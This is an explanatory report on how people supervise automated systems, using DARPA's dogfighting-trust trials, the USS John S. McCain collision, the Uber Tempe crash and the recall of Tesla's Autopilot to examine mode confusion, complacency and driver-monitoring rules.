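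These results are much weaker than those from the test with five drivers, for which Morrison and colleagues report accuracy of up to 95 percent or more and detection in as little as 0.2 seconds. Kohlmorgen and colleagues needed at least ten seconds of EEG for reliable classification, although their software updated its answer every 0.2 seconds. If both tests used similar software, the 0.2 seconds that Morrison and colleagues report may be the time between updates rather than the time needed to detect a change. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 280 metres in ten seconds, so the system could postpone a message during a long demanding period but could not respond to a sudden emergency.

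Reaction times improved significantly on average in the 11 drivers for whom the software withheld words. The researchers had not yet added this feature when they tested the first six drivers. They describe an improvement of about 100 milliseconds, which they calculate would shorten the stopping distance at 100 kilometres an hour by 2.8 metres.

But most of the improvement came from leaving out the slow reactions. Suppose a driver responds in 900 milliseconds during easy periods and 1,100 during busy ones, for an average of 1,000. If the software withholds every word during the busy periods, the average falls to 900 milliseconds, although the driver is no faster. The study therefore supports delaying unimportant messages, such as service reminders. It does not show that drivers would brake sooner for hazards the car can't postpone, such as a child running into the road.

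Practice may also have contributed, because the session with withheld words always came second. The first six drivers heard all the words in both sessions, so comparing their two sessions could help show how much practice contributed.

A carmaker could get some of the benefit without EEG. The car can already detect when the driver is turning, braking hard or changing lanes, and could hold back a phone call until the manoeuvre is over. This method can't detect silent counting, but every driver can use it without half an hour of calibration. Carmakers adopted cameras that track the driver's eyes and head, which also avoid electrodes. But the cameras measure where a driver is looking, and Kohlmorgen's participants could watch the road while doing subtraction in their heads, so cameras could miss that kind of distraction.

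### Measuring trust while software flies

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which began in 2019, instead aimed to let the pilot stop attending to the flying. It developed software that could fly a fighter in close combat so that, if the software was good enough, the pilot could concentrate on directing other aircraft and managing the battle. Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen in a Dogfight* (2019) compares this role to that of a team captain.

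A University of Iowa project set out to learn whether pilots trusted flight software or took over the controls, according to the Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat*. Test pilots at the university's Operator Performance Laboratory flew in a two-seat L-29 jet trainer. *Automating Flight Control*, a news report on the trials, explains that the software generated flight commands and a safety pilot carried them out. Sensors recorded the test pilot's physiological responses and where their head was pointing.

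DARPA also considered a measure from self-driving cars, "miles per disengagement", which is the average distance driven between human takeovers. It is easy to calculate but can improve when the supervisor is inattentive. Suppose the software makes one serious error every 100 miles. A supervisor who catches 90 percent of the errors will take over about every 111 miles. One who has stopped paying attention and catches only 10 percent will take over every 1,000 miles, so the system will appear nine times better even though it is more dangerous. An FAA briefing on trust (2022) cites RAND Corporation research in warning that miles alone are not enough and that the operator has to be engaged.

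Gaze helps distinguish these cases, but it doesn't measure trust directly. A pilot who looks away from the flight instruments may trust the software or be overloaded by another task. Researchers in the MIT drone experiment counted looking away as distraction, whereas in Air Combat Evolution it could be a sign of success. The right interpretation depends on whether the software can safely handle the situation while the pilot looks away.

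Researchers tried to compare pilots' trust with the software's actual ability. SoarTech, which led the first phase of the trust research, modeled each pilot's trust from their physiological data and how they used the system. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* describes the next step as calibrating that trust to what the dogfighting software could do, perhaps with visual or audio signals of its state and planned actions. A pilot who trusts a weak system too much should check the flying more often, while one who keeps checking a dependable system could spend more time on the battle.

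DefenseScoop's *DOD issues open call to industry seeking new tools for evaluating warfighter* notes that by December 2022, software from the programme had controlled the X-62A, a modified F-16 also known as VISTA, in real flight. It also reports that the Pentagon was asking companies for new ways to evaluate troops' trust in AI, so the Pentagon evidently did not consider the measurement problem solved.

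The most relevant recent experiment is in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026), by Smith and Thomas Schnell, who directs the Iowa laboratory. Pilots went through live combat manoeuvres in an aircraft that software appeared to be flying, while they worked on other combat tasks with and without a system designed to direct their attention appropriately. Smith and Schnell measured the pilots' gaze, head position, workload and trust. With the system, the pilots performed better overall, reported or showed greater trust, and had a lower workload.

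Greater trust is an improvement only if the software is reliable enough to justify it. A pilot who never monitors the flying could score well on the other tasks and feel less burdened until the software makes a mistake. A stricter test would introduce occasional errors without warning and measure how often pilots noticed them, how long they took and whether they could still recover the aircraft. It would also include flights without errors, to check whether pilots took over unnecessarily.

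## USS John S. McCain: replacing touchscreens with physical controls

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned left across the path of an oil tanker, the Alnic MC, in the Singapore Strait. The tanker's bow tore open a sleeping compartment below the waterline, and ten sailors died. For three minutes before the collision, the destroyer's bridge crew had been trying to find out why the helmsman couldn't steer. An eye-tracking sensor would have shown them staring at their instruments. The steering worked, but the console beside the helmsman's had control of it, and nobody had noticed.

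### Three minutes and 19 seconds

According to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* (2017), the captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, saw at about 05:19 that the helmsman was struggling to hold course while also adjusting the ship's speed. Sanchez told him to keep steering and ordered a second sailor to take over the throttles at the next console, called the lee helm. During the handover, steering control also moved to the lee helm.

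| Time | What happened | Station controlling the rudders |
|---|---|---|
| 05:20:39 | Steering moves to the lee helm and the rudders return to the centre | Lee helm |
| 05:21:00 | The helmsman reports that he has lost steering | Lee helm |
| 05:22:07 | The left propeller shaft slows; the right one does not | Lee helm |
| 05:23:01 | Sailors at the back of the ship take over | Aft steering |
| 05:23:16 | The bridge takes control back | Helm |
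| 05:23:24 | The two shafts finally match | Helm |
| 05:23:27 | Sailors at the back take over again | Aft steering |
| 05:23:44 | The ship has almost stopped turning | Aft steering |
| 05:23:58 | The tanker hits | Aft steering |

The helmsman had been holding a little right rudder against the current, so the ship began to drift left once the rudders centred. Each of the two propeller shafts has its own throttle, and the software can link, or "gang", the throttles so that moving one moves both. The handover had unlinked them. The lee helmsman remembered ticking the box to link them again, but the ship's logs show that they stayed unlinked. When Sanchez ordered a lower speed, the lee helmsman slowed only the left shaft, and the right one pushed the bow further left.

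The recorded headings give a rough idea of how much each mistake mattered. In the 64 seconds before the captain's order to slow down, the ship turned about 13 degrees. In the next 80 seconds it turned about 33 degrees, roughly twice as fast. Some of the second turn came from a third mistake, which was that the sailor who took over steering at the back of the ship did not check the rudder control there, which was set to 33 degrees of left rudder.

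Pressing a large red button on the helmsman's console would have quickly returned steering control to him. *NTSB Report McCain Collision*, PassageMaker's reproduction of the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) findings, states that pressing it when he first lost steering would probably have avoided the collision. But he and several shipmates thought the button sent control to the back of the ship. When somebody on the bridge did press it, apparently to help the sailors at the back, it took control away from those sailors.

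After the crew matched the shafts and applied right rudder, the ship almost stopped turning within 20 seconds. The tanker hit the ship 14 seconds later. The crew therefore could have recovered in time if they had known what was wrong, but they did not have enough time to find out by trial and error.

### Why an attentive crew did not know who was steering

This was mode confusion involving more than one setting. In computer-assisted mode, operators at both stations had to press a button before steering could move between them. In backup manual mode, any other station could take steering without the helmsman's agreement. Designers had a good reason to allow this, since sailors elsewhere on the ship might need to take over after an attack on the bridge.

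Sanchez had chosen backup manual mode at 04:36, after another false alarm from the steering system. Miller, Rose and colleagues (2019), reporting for the news organisation ProPublica, found that the system had issued alerts on 63 occasions that August, mostly about steering. Engineers were waiting in Singapore to examine it. Sanchez and two other captains had agreed that the automated functions were too complex for crowded waters. He turned some of the automation off because he distrusted it, so automation complacency doesn't explain his choice. Turning it off also removed the protection against an accidental transfer.

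The same alarms probably misled the crew later, when the wheel stopped working. After dozens of steering faults in a month, a broken steering system was a reasonable first guess, and it was much less natural to ask whether the next console had control. Nuisance alarms often lead operators to dismiss real failures, but here they probably made the crew more likely to believe in a failure that hadn't happened.

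Each console showed which station was in control, but Miller and colleagues describe the indicator as a small box with green text only slightly larger than ordinary print. The helmsman also had a real wheel, which turned normally whether or not it was connected to anything. When he tested it by turning it slightly left and then right, the ship did not respond, so he knew something was wrong but not what it was.

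When steering moved to the lee helm, it also changed from backup manual to computer-assisted mode, according to the NTSB passage that Professional Mariner quotes. The officer in charge of the bridge didn't know this. The full name of the red button's function was "emergency override to manual". According to *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, Soule's commentary on the official reports, she told investigators she skipped that step of the emergency procedure because she thought the system was already in manual mode.

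A better display might not have solved the throttle problem. NTSB investigators who visited a similar destroyer could see the propeller speeds from almost anywhere on the bridge, yet nobody on McCain noticed the mismatch for more than a minute. The officers were focused on the steering, which they believed had failed. The second-in-command noticed that the ship was slowing less than it should and told the captain, who then ordered an even lower speed.

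Investigators never established which action transferred steering to the lee helm. The helmsman, the lee helmsman and their supervisor all denied touching anything that could have caused the transfer. The NTSB used the system's logs to rule out a malfunction and concluded that someone had probably taken control at the lee helm by mistake.

### Training and tiredness

The chief petty officer responsible for training the helmsmen had received 30 minutes to an hour of instruction on the system. The helmsman had joined the Navy six months before the collision and had steered the ship alone six times. The lee helmsman and the supervisor were on loan from USS Antietam, a cruiser with different controls. Sanchez signed the supervisor's qualification on the day he arrived.

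Formal qualification would not necessarily have revealed the gap. Soule points out that McCain's helmsmen could qualify without showing that they could transfer steering or engine control between stations. The ship's written procedures didn't explain how to transfer steering, and the technical manual didn't explain how to link the throttles, so more studying would have been of limited help.

The 14 people on the bridge watch were also tired. They had averaged about five hours of rest in the previous 24, and the NTSB singled out the lee helmsman as acutely fatigued. Fatigue may explain why he moved only one throttle, but a rested sailor with the same training could have made the same mistake, and the investigation cannot separate the effects of fatigue from those of training.

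An attempt to protect the crew's sleep may have contributed to the collision. Sanchez's officers had advised him to bring in a larger, more experienced team before the ship entered the strait, but he set the change for 06:00, partly to let those sailors sleep another hour. He had in mind USS Fitzgerald, another destroyer, which had collided with a container ship two months earlier after reports of very long working weeks. With enough rested sailors, he would not have had to choose between sleep and an earlier change. The Navy concluded that bringing in the team in time would probably have prevented the McCain's collision.

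### Physical throttles

The Navy surveyed its crews after the accident. In USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019), Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw ship programmes, said that crews most often asked for throttles they could use. He described the touchscreens as a case of "just because you can doesn't mean you should". The Navy had no specification for bridge design, so shipbuilders had a lot of freedom. Another admiral wanted basic information such as heading to appear in the same place on every screen.

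The survey recorded sailors' preferences and did not test their performance. Still, there is good reason to expect fewer mistakes with physical throttles, because sailors can see and feel from two levers side by side whether both engines have the same order. The NTSB also valued the immediate feedback from physical controls, in a passage that Task & Purpose quotes.

Physical levers address the mismatched thrust, but they would not have stopped steering control from moving to the lee helm, and the helmsman's wheel was already physical. Levers can also mislead an operator if control moves to a station where the levers are set differently, as happened to the pilot of the Predator B that crashed near Nogales. A safe transfer between stations needs an obvious sign of who has control and a check that the levers match the current orders.

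The Navy planned to fit the first throttles on USS Ramage in the summer of 2020. Miller and colleagues reported a seven-year programme to retrofit 32 destroyers and build the new controls into later ships. The ships would keep their touchscreens in a simpler form. *NSWCPD Hosts Steering & Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit* (Sullivan, 2023) reports that crews from USS Mitscher and USS Mahan attended a week of training on the throttles in November 2022. When Fitzgerald's crew did similar training in May 2023, their ship was still about a year from receiving the system. The number of destroyers with physical throttles by 2026 is not publicly known.

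Meanwhile, the Navy began introducing different control software, which it owns and first developed for aircraft carriers. Ell (2025) reports in *First Group of DDG-51 Arleigh Burke-class Guided-Missile Destroyer Sailors Receive Ship Control* that USS Delbert D. Black would be the first destroyer to get it. The Navy was still supporting two older systems, including the kind McCain had, so sailors who move between destroyers will continue to encounter different controls for some years, as the two from Antietam did.

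### Procedures, practice and sleep

New instructions took effect much sooner than new equipment. Within months, the Navy told destroyer captains to always have one sailor steer and another control the speed when using the system. Sanchez had ordered the same arrangement, but in the middle of heavy traffic. Making it permanent means the crew doesn't have to transfer the throttles at a dangerous moment. In autumn 2018, the Navy also began requiring captains to certify that their crews could transfer control between stations.

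The NTSB's press release on its investigation of the collision lists seven recommendations. One would keep destroyers in computer-assisted steering except in emergencies. That would again require two people to agree before steering is transferred, but captains will resist it if the automated modes keep producing false alarms.

Crews can now practise for a loss of steering without endangering a ship, using a copy of a destroyer's bridge at a Navy laboratory in Philadelphia where instructors simulate faults. Useful training would include both steering failures and cases in which control has moved to another station, since a crew that practises only failures will learn to expect them. The Navy's accounts of the training do not cover whether it has reduced mistakes at sea.

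The surface fleet also ordered ships in late 2017 to adopt watch schedules that fit the body clock. Many had used "five and dimes", a rotation of five hours on watch and ten off. Because that cycle lasts 15 hours, a sailor who starts a watch at midnight starts the next at three in the afternoon and the one after that at six in the morning, so the time for sleep keeps shifting too. Three hours on and nine off makes a 12-hour cycle, which gives each sailor the same two watches every day and a regular time to sleep.

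Nita Shattuck and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School compared these schedules on a deployed aircraft carrier and favoured the fixed one. Some of its benefit could have come from the lighter load rather than the body clock, because it puts each person on watch for six hours a day, while five and dimes require eight. The fixed schedule also needs four teams instead of three, and a ship short of qualified people may be unable to form the fourth.

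The order did not solve the problem quickly. In 2021, four years after the collision, the GAO estimated that only 14 percent of surface fleet officers got adequate sleep and that 67 percent slept five hours or less a day, about as little as McCain's bridge team had rested. A watch schedule governs only the hours on watch, and sailors also have maintenance, paperwork and drills to do outside those hours.

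### Did the accident begin with the software contract?

In *Machine Failing*, Ding argues that accidents such as Vincennes, Patriot and McCain begin with how the military buys software. He thinks the "waterfall" sequence that Hawley criticised, in which designers consult operators only near the end, causes accidents in three ways. Designers produce interfaces that are hard to use under pressure, they fail to discover how crews will actually operate the system, and they hear about known problems too late to fix them cheaply.

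The Navy's wider review of its 2017 accidents found "a tendency of designers to add automation based on economic benefits" without considering its effect on operators. Much about the McCain fits that description. The Navy signed the first contract for the touchscreen system in 2008, partly so that as few as three people could run a bridge. The people who modernised it did not consult the Navy's own human factors specialists, and the touchscreen throttles conflicted with the Navy's and the Pentagon's existing design principles. Sailors turned the touchscreen off to prevent accidental rudder changes.

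Two older theories compete with Ding's. Normal accidents theory holds that some systems are so complex, and their parts so closely linked, that small faults will sometimes combine into disasters however careful people are. The McCain collision offers some support, because a change of station, unlinked throttles, a current and a crowded strait interacted within three minutes, and the crew could not work out how. But the individual hazards were predictable. Anyone who knew that one station could take over steering without confirmation from another could have foreseen that somebody would do it by accident. A larger indicator and a required confirmation would have made the system easier to understand and kept its emergency function.

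According to the other theory, on high reliability organisations, safety depends mainly on an organisation's habits, such as respect for expertise and willingness to learn from small failures. This theory is the closest to the NTSB's official conclusion. *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to poor training and inadequate procedures. The hurried qualifications, the tired crew and the captain's decision to delay bringing in the larger team also support this theory.

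The collision of USS Fitzgerald also points to causes other than touchscreens. That ship belonged to the same fleet but did not have the new bridge system. The officer in charge mistook one approaching ship for another, did not call the captain, and acted only about a minute before the impact, which killed seven sailors. The fleet's lack of time for training and rest could help explain both accidents. Destroyers had also used the new system since 2011 without a major accident.

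Ding accepts that fatigue and training mattered, but argues that better habits would not have corrected the design or the missing instructions. He also challenges the rival theory's recommendation that high reliability organisations let experienced operators depart from procedure when they see a problem. Sanchez did this when he avoided the automated modes, and it made the accident possible.

Ding's evidence is weaker on how often waterfall development causes accidents. He chose three accidents and found the same method behind each, but the military has developed most of its software that way, including systems that have never had a serious accident. Comparing accident rates under different methods would be a better test. His one contrasting case is Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that works closely with users. When its flight-planning tool struggled during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul,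 engineers fixed it within 12 hours with help from the people using it. This is a good example of fast repair, but it covers a single 17-day operation, and Ding acknowledges that a planning error there would have had different consequences from a failure on a warship.

Ding best explains why an accidental transfer was so easy to make and so hard to notice on the McCain, but the organisational account better explains why this particular crew could not recover from it that night.

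Ding also doubted that the redesigned controls would draw on users' opinions, but the later software gives some reason for optimism. NAVSEA, the Navy command that buys and maintains ships, says that operator feedback has shaped the software's interface over time, and Ell describes a human factors engineer helping with the design. Delbert D. Black's crew also gave their views during training, but by then the Navy had already built the version they would take to sea. It remains to be seen whether the Navy will change the software when the crew finds something wrong.

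## Cars with a person at the wheel: test drivers and driver assistance

The person supervising an automated car often works alone, with no captain or lookout to notice a lapse. Uber's test drivers had a colleague in the passenger seat until the autumn of 2017, when the company began sending them out by themselves. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of its cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself while the test driver streamed a television show on her phone.

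Uber had fitted a Volvo with an experimental system that could follow a mapped route, change lanes and stop at traffic lights. Because the system was unfinished, the test driver had to watch the road throughout and take over in an emergency. Her duties were much like those of a Level 2 driver, even though Uber was trying to build a car that needed no driver.

### Six seconds in Tempe

The car recorded what its sensors detected and what its software planned. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

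| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The classification changes to "other", an unknown object that the software assumes will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The classification changes to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | It returns to "other", now partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around it |
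| 1.2 | It returns to "bicycle", now directly ahead; the software recognises an emergency and begins a one-second pause |
| 0.2 | The pause ends, an alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The test driver turns the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers also had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although test drivers routinely encountered them.

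Uber added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and the driver had a chance to take over, but the software did not alert her. Auto GCAS also delays its response to avoid annoying the pilot, but it waits only while an automatic recovery is still possible, whereas Uber's software started waiting after it had recognised an emergency. After the pause, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not just to reduce the severity of the impact.

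Uber had also limited both how hard the software could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software detected the emergency. If the car had started braking immediately, within those limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 35 miles an hour, compared with 39 in the actual crash. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23.

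The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Volvo's system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so real results might have been worse.

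### Where the test driver was looking

The NTSB also analysed video from a camera facing the test driver. She spent 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, or almost 11 minutes, looking down toward where she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The final look began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds.

Uber's test driver had stopped watching the road well before a long watch could have worn her out. Her longest look down, 26.5 seconds, came more than 23 minutes before the car hit Herzberg, on the same stretch of road. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue and called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The timing of the crash alone might suggest a vigilance decrement, because Uber's software had been driving for 19 minutes without a break, and Mary Cummings, who ran the MIT drone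 experiment, has found that people's brain activity in a driving simulator fell after about 20 minutes.

She had reason to think the car could handle the route, since she had completed it 73 times with the software driving and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Her behaviour was still a serious breach of the rules, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the car as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor oversight and lack of protection against complacency as contributing factors.

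The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. This seems cautious, because the investigators subtracted the full 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time before impact. A braking car covers only about half the distance it would have covered at a constant speed, so an attentive driver probably would have had about another second.

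### One driver instead of two

Before the autumn of 2017, a person in the passenger seat of each Uber test car used a laptop to follow the car's path and record unusual events. Uber then gave the driver a tablet that made recording simpler, which let the company put more cars on the road with the same staff. The Navy had a similar aim when it bought a bridge system that as few as three people could run. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people in each test car.

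Watching the road was not the second person's main job, and they might have been typing when Herzberg stepped into the road. But a colleague would almost certainly have noticed a television show playing throughout the drive, and few people would start one with a colleague sitting beside them. Removing that person also meant the driver had to use the tablet herself, which gave her another reason to look away from the road.

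Uber could have supervised its drivers through the cameras it had installed. Managers told the NTSB that they seldom checked the video, and usually did so only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, such checks caught 18 drivers breaking the company's phone policy, and Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. Uber should have realized from those cases that the problem was not confined to one person, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of this driver before the crash, and she had received a performance reward a few months earlier.

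### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later with the changes below. The military practices compared with them are similar, but Uber did not necessarily copy them.

| Uber's change | Similar military measure | Would it have helped in Tempe? |
|---|---|---|
| Two people in each car | The experienced colleague who was missing from his usual seat on USS Vincennes | Probably, mainly by discouraging phone use |
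| A camera that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds | The chimes in the MIT drone experiment, though those followed a fixed cycle | Probably, if supervisors acted on earlier reports |
| At most four hours' driving per shift, with a break after two | Shorter radar watches | No; she had been driving for only about 45 minutes |
| At least 30 hours of new instruction | Patriot retraining | Doubtful; she had already practised avoiding pedestrians |
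| Volvo's automatic braking left on | Auto GCAS | Probably |

Uber also removed the pause and rewrote the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and stopped the car in time.

Uber also limited its tests to 25 miles an hour, down from 45, which cuts braking distance by about 70 percent. This change had no military equivalent, because a naval commander cannot control the speed of an incoming missile.

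Uber made all these changes together and then tested only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so nobody can tell from its record which of them worked. It expected to need four to five years to introduce a full safety management system, but agreed to sell its self-driving unit in December 2020, before that time had passed.

### Tesla's Autopilot and the 2023 recall

Uber could dismiss its test drivers, but Tesla sold Autopilot, which combines cruise control with automatic steering, to private owners who had no supervisor. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) reviews the board's earlier investigations of Level 2 cars, beginning with a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016. In each investigation, the board had attributed the crash partly to the driver relying too much on the automation and not paying attention.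 A driver who died in Mountain View, California, had been playing a game on his phone.

The board mainly criticized the cars for using force on the steering wheel to measure the driver's attention. A driver can apply that force while reading a message, so it doesn't show whether the driver is watching the road or thinking about driving. Officials had similarly treated a person's presence at the controls of the Patriot missile system as proof of human control.

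The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, spent two years investigating roughly 1,000 crashes involving Autopilot. According to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*, it found that the system gave drivers a false sense of security. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, conceding that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". It sent the cars a software update with five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes:

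- an optional setting that lets drivers start Autopilot with one pull of a lever, and turns off both steering and cruise control if they override the steering;
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways;
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on;
- a one-week suspension from Autopilot after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera;
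- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen in two models.

The one-pull setting addresses mode confusion. Previously, nudging the wheel could cancel the automatic steering but leave the cruise control on. Because the car kept its speed, the driver might not realise that it had stopped steering, much as the crew of USS John S. McCain didn't realise which console had control. With the new setting, the car also slows down, which the driver can feel. But Tesla left the setting off by default in recalled cars, and drivers could switch it on or off even while moving.

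By May 2024 NHTSA had identified 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. In nine, the car hit something in its path. Six involved a loss of grip, and five happened after the driver accidentally turned off the automated steering. With the cabin camera covered, NHTSA's test centre found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Tesla had meanwhile changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring that follows activation.

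These results are good reasons to doubt the remedy, but they don't show whether it reduced crashes. Twenty crashes could be many or few, depending on how far people drove with Autopilot on. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update, which would allow a comparison of crash rates. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or nearly 99 percent, as having received the update by January 2026, but that figure measures only installation, not whether the update worked.

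Comparing Tesla with other makers is just as hard. Tesla submitted about 85 percent of the Level 2 crash reports that NHTSA received from July 2021 to December 2025, but its cars automatically send the company much of the data needed for those reports. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a post on an online forum, nearly two weeks after the crash. The NTSB concludes that crashes with Level 2 systems are probably underreported.

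### What counts as looking at the road

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways while a camera tracks their eyes and head. Camera tracking measures attention better than force on the wheel does, but two fatal crashes in early 2024 showed that the system could still classify a distracted driver as attentive.

In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at almost 75 miles an hour hit a stationary car. In the last five seconds, its driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and glanced at the road after each look, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance at the road reset the warning timer, so the system treated him as attentive even though he had spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen.

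The formula for people who switch between tasks suited the slow drones in the MIT simulation, but it assumes that people notice a problem as soon as they look back at a task. This driver looked back at the road three times and apparently didn't notice a stopped car ahead. A driver has to look long enough to understand what is there.

The San Antonio driver had also received warnings 29 and eight seconds before the crash. They may have drawn his eyes back to the road, but he still spent between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds looking elsewhere. Another chime might not have helped him much, but slowing the car or withdrawing assistance after repeated lapses would have reduced the danger.

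A driver in Philadelphia was facing the windscreen for the last five seconds before her car hit two stationary vehicles at 72 miles an hour. She was impaired, speeding through a work zone, and probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. To see whether the camera could detect this, investigators put a test driver in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look directly at a phone. The system consistently recorded that he was looking at the windscreen.

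The test used one person in one car model, so it can't show how often monitoring fails in general. But it does show a specific gap in the monitoring that drivers could exploit deliberately or fall into by accident.

The NTSB cites several studies of everyday driving, including one from 2025, which found that people did more things unrelated to driving with Level 2 assistance on than when driving manually. Some also found that drivers took longer glances away from the road. Some of the difference could arise because drivers turn the assistance on when the road is quiet or when they want to use their phones. Either way, a carmaker should expect the system to be on when drivers are distracted.

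### The rules in 2026

European rules are now stricter than American ones. The European Union has required new models to have systems that warn distracted drivers since 2024, and has required them in all new cars since July 2026. The systems must work whether the person is driving manually or using Level 2 assistance.

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings, sets tougher tests for carmakers that want its top score. The system those tests call for comes much closer to measuring sustained attention than the one in the San Antonio Ford.

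| | Ford in the 2024 crashes | Euro NCAP's tests |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks | Not counted together | Detected after 10 seconds in total within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | Under half a second could be enough | 2 seconds |
| Phone at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

The driver in San Antonio would have exceeded the ten-second limit. Carmakers are not legally required to meet these conditions for a good rating, but they have a reason to because buyers are interested in ratings.

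The United States had no federal performance standard for driver monitoring when the NTSB published its findings in March 2026, though carmakers could already sell hands-free systems. NHTSA had been studying the subject for years and presented early results in November 2025. The NTSB had asked for a standard in 2020, and after the Ford crashes it again called for better monitoring, along with automatic crash reports and limits on speeding with BlueCruise.

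Many countries outside the United States apply United Nations vehicle rules. Regulation No. 171 requires Level 2 systems to monitor the driver's engagement and give escalating warnings. Regulation No. 157 covers Level 3 driving on motorways. When a Level 3 car needs the driver to take over, it must normally allow at least ten seconds before it begins to stop. In the United States, each state decides whether to allow Level 3 cars on its roads.

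### Five seconds at 70 miles an hour

A car at 70 miles an hour covers about 31 metres every second. If its driver needs five seconds to regain awareness, the car travels about 156 metres before the driver can respond sensibly. Braking at 0.8 g takes another 62 metres, so the car needs about 219 metres to stop.

That calculation starts when something draws the driver's attention back to the road. If the camera sounds a warning only after the driver has looked away for five seconds, the car travels another 156 metres, for a total of 375 metres. A three-second limit reduces the total to about 313 metres. Both totals assume that the hazard is already there when the driver looks away.

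The Level 3 rule gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over, or 313 metres at this speed, while the car continues to drive. That is enough for someone who needs five seconds, but only if the car detects early enough that it is reaching its limits. A driver who has fallen asleep may need far longer. At Level 2, the car may give no warning, because the driver is responsible for watching for what it misses.

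The same arithmetic suggests an earlier alert alone might not have saved Herzberg. She was about 107 metres away when the radar first detected her. At 44 miles an hour, a driver who needed the full five seconds would have travelled 99 metres before braking, and would still have hit her at more than 30 miles an hour. A driver who had only glanced away might have recovered sooner. The best protection would have been a driver who was already watching or a car that could brake by itself.

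### What drivers could learn

Airlines had similar problems when they automated their cockpits. They first added pages to the manuals, then taught pilots how the automation behaved, how it affected their attention and how it changed their job. In 2019, researchers who had worked on cockpit automation proposed teaching drivers of partly automated cars the same three topics.

Drivers would learn which tasks each function performs, how to tell whether it is on, and what can make it turn itself off. They would learn where the sensors are and what can block them, such as a mattress tied to the roof that hangs over a camera. They would also learn that even the engineers don't know about some failures, and that a software update can change how the car behaves.

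Drivers would also learn about their own limits. People tend to overestimate how well they can pay attention and how fast they can take over. Once a car has a warning system, they may rely mainly on it to notice danger instead of using it as a backup.

Finally, drivers would decide before a trip when to use the automation. A drowsy driver may want to hand control to the car, but having less to do could make them sleepier. With a rule made in advance, like the doctrine statements that Aegis crews prepare, the driver would not have to judge this while tired.

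The proposal rests partly on the steep fall in airline crashes after such training spread in the 1990s. But other things also improved then, and airline pilots practise regularly with a colleague beside them. Some evidence suggests that even brief advice changes how drivers use automation, but ordinary driver education has a poor record of reducing crashes. Uber's test driver had three weeks of training and still watched her phone. Training is more likely to help a driver who misunderstands the car than one who knows the rule and ignores it.

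### How far the military remedies transfer

A company's test drivers are much closer to a military crew than private owners are.

| | Military crews | Test drivers | Private owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The service chooses and can reassign them | Uber checked age and driving record | Almost anyone with a licence |
| Training | Courses, simulators and exercises | At least three weeks at Uber | Often just a manual or a talk at the dealership |
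| Discipline | Commanders can correct or remove them | Managers can, if they check | Warnings and temporary suspensions |
| Shift limits | Commanders set them, staff permitting | Employers can enforce them | Drivers mostly decide for themselves |
| Second person | Common | Possible, at a cost | A passenger has no duty to watch |
| Time to react | Seconds for missiles, often longer for drones | A few seconds in Tempe | Often a second or two |

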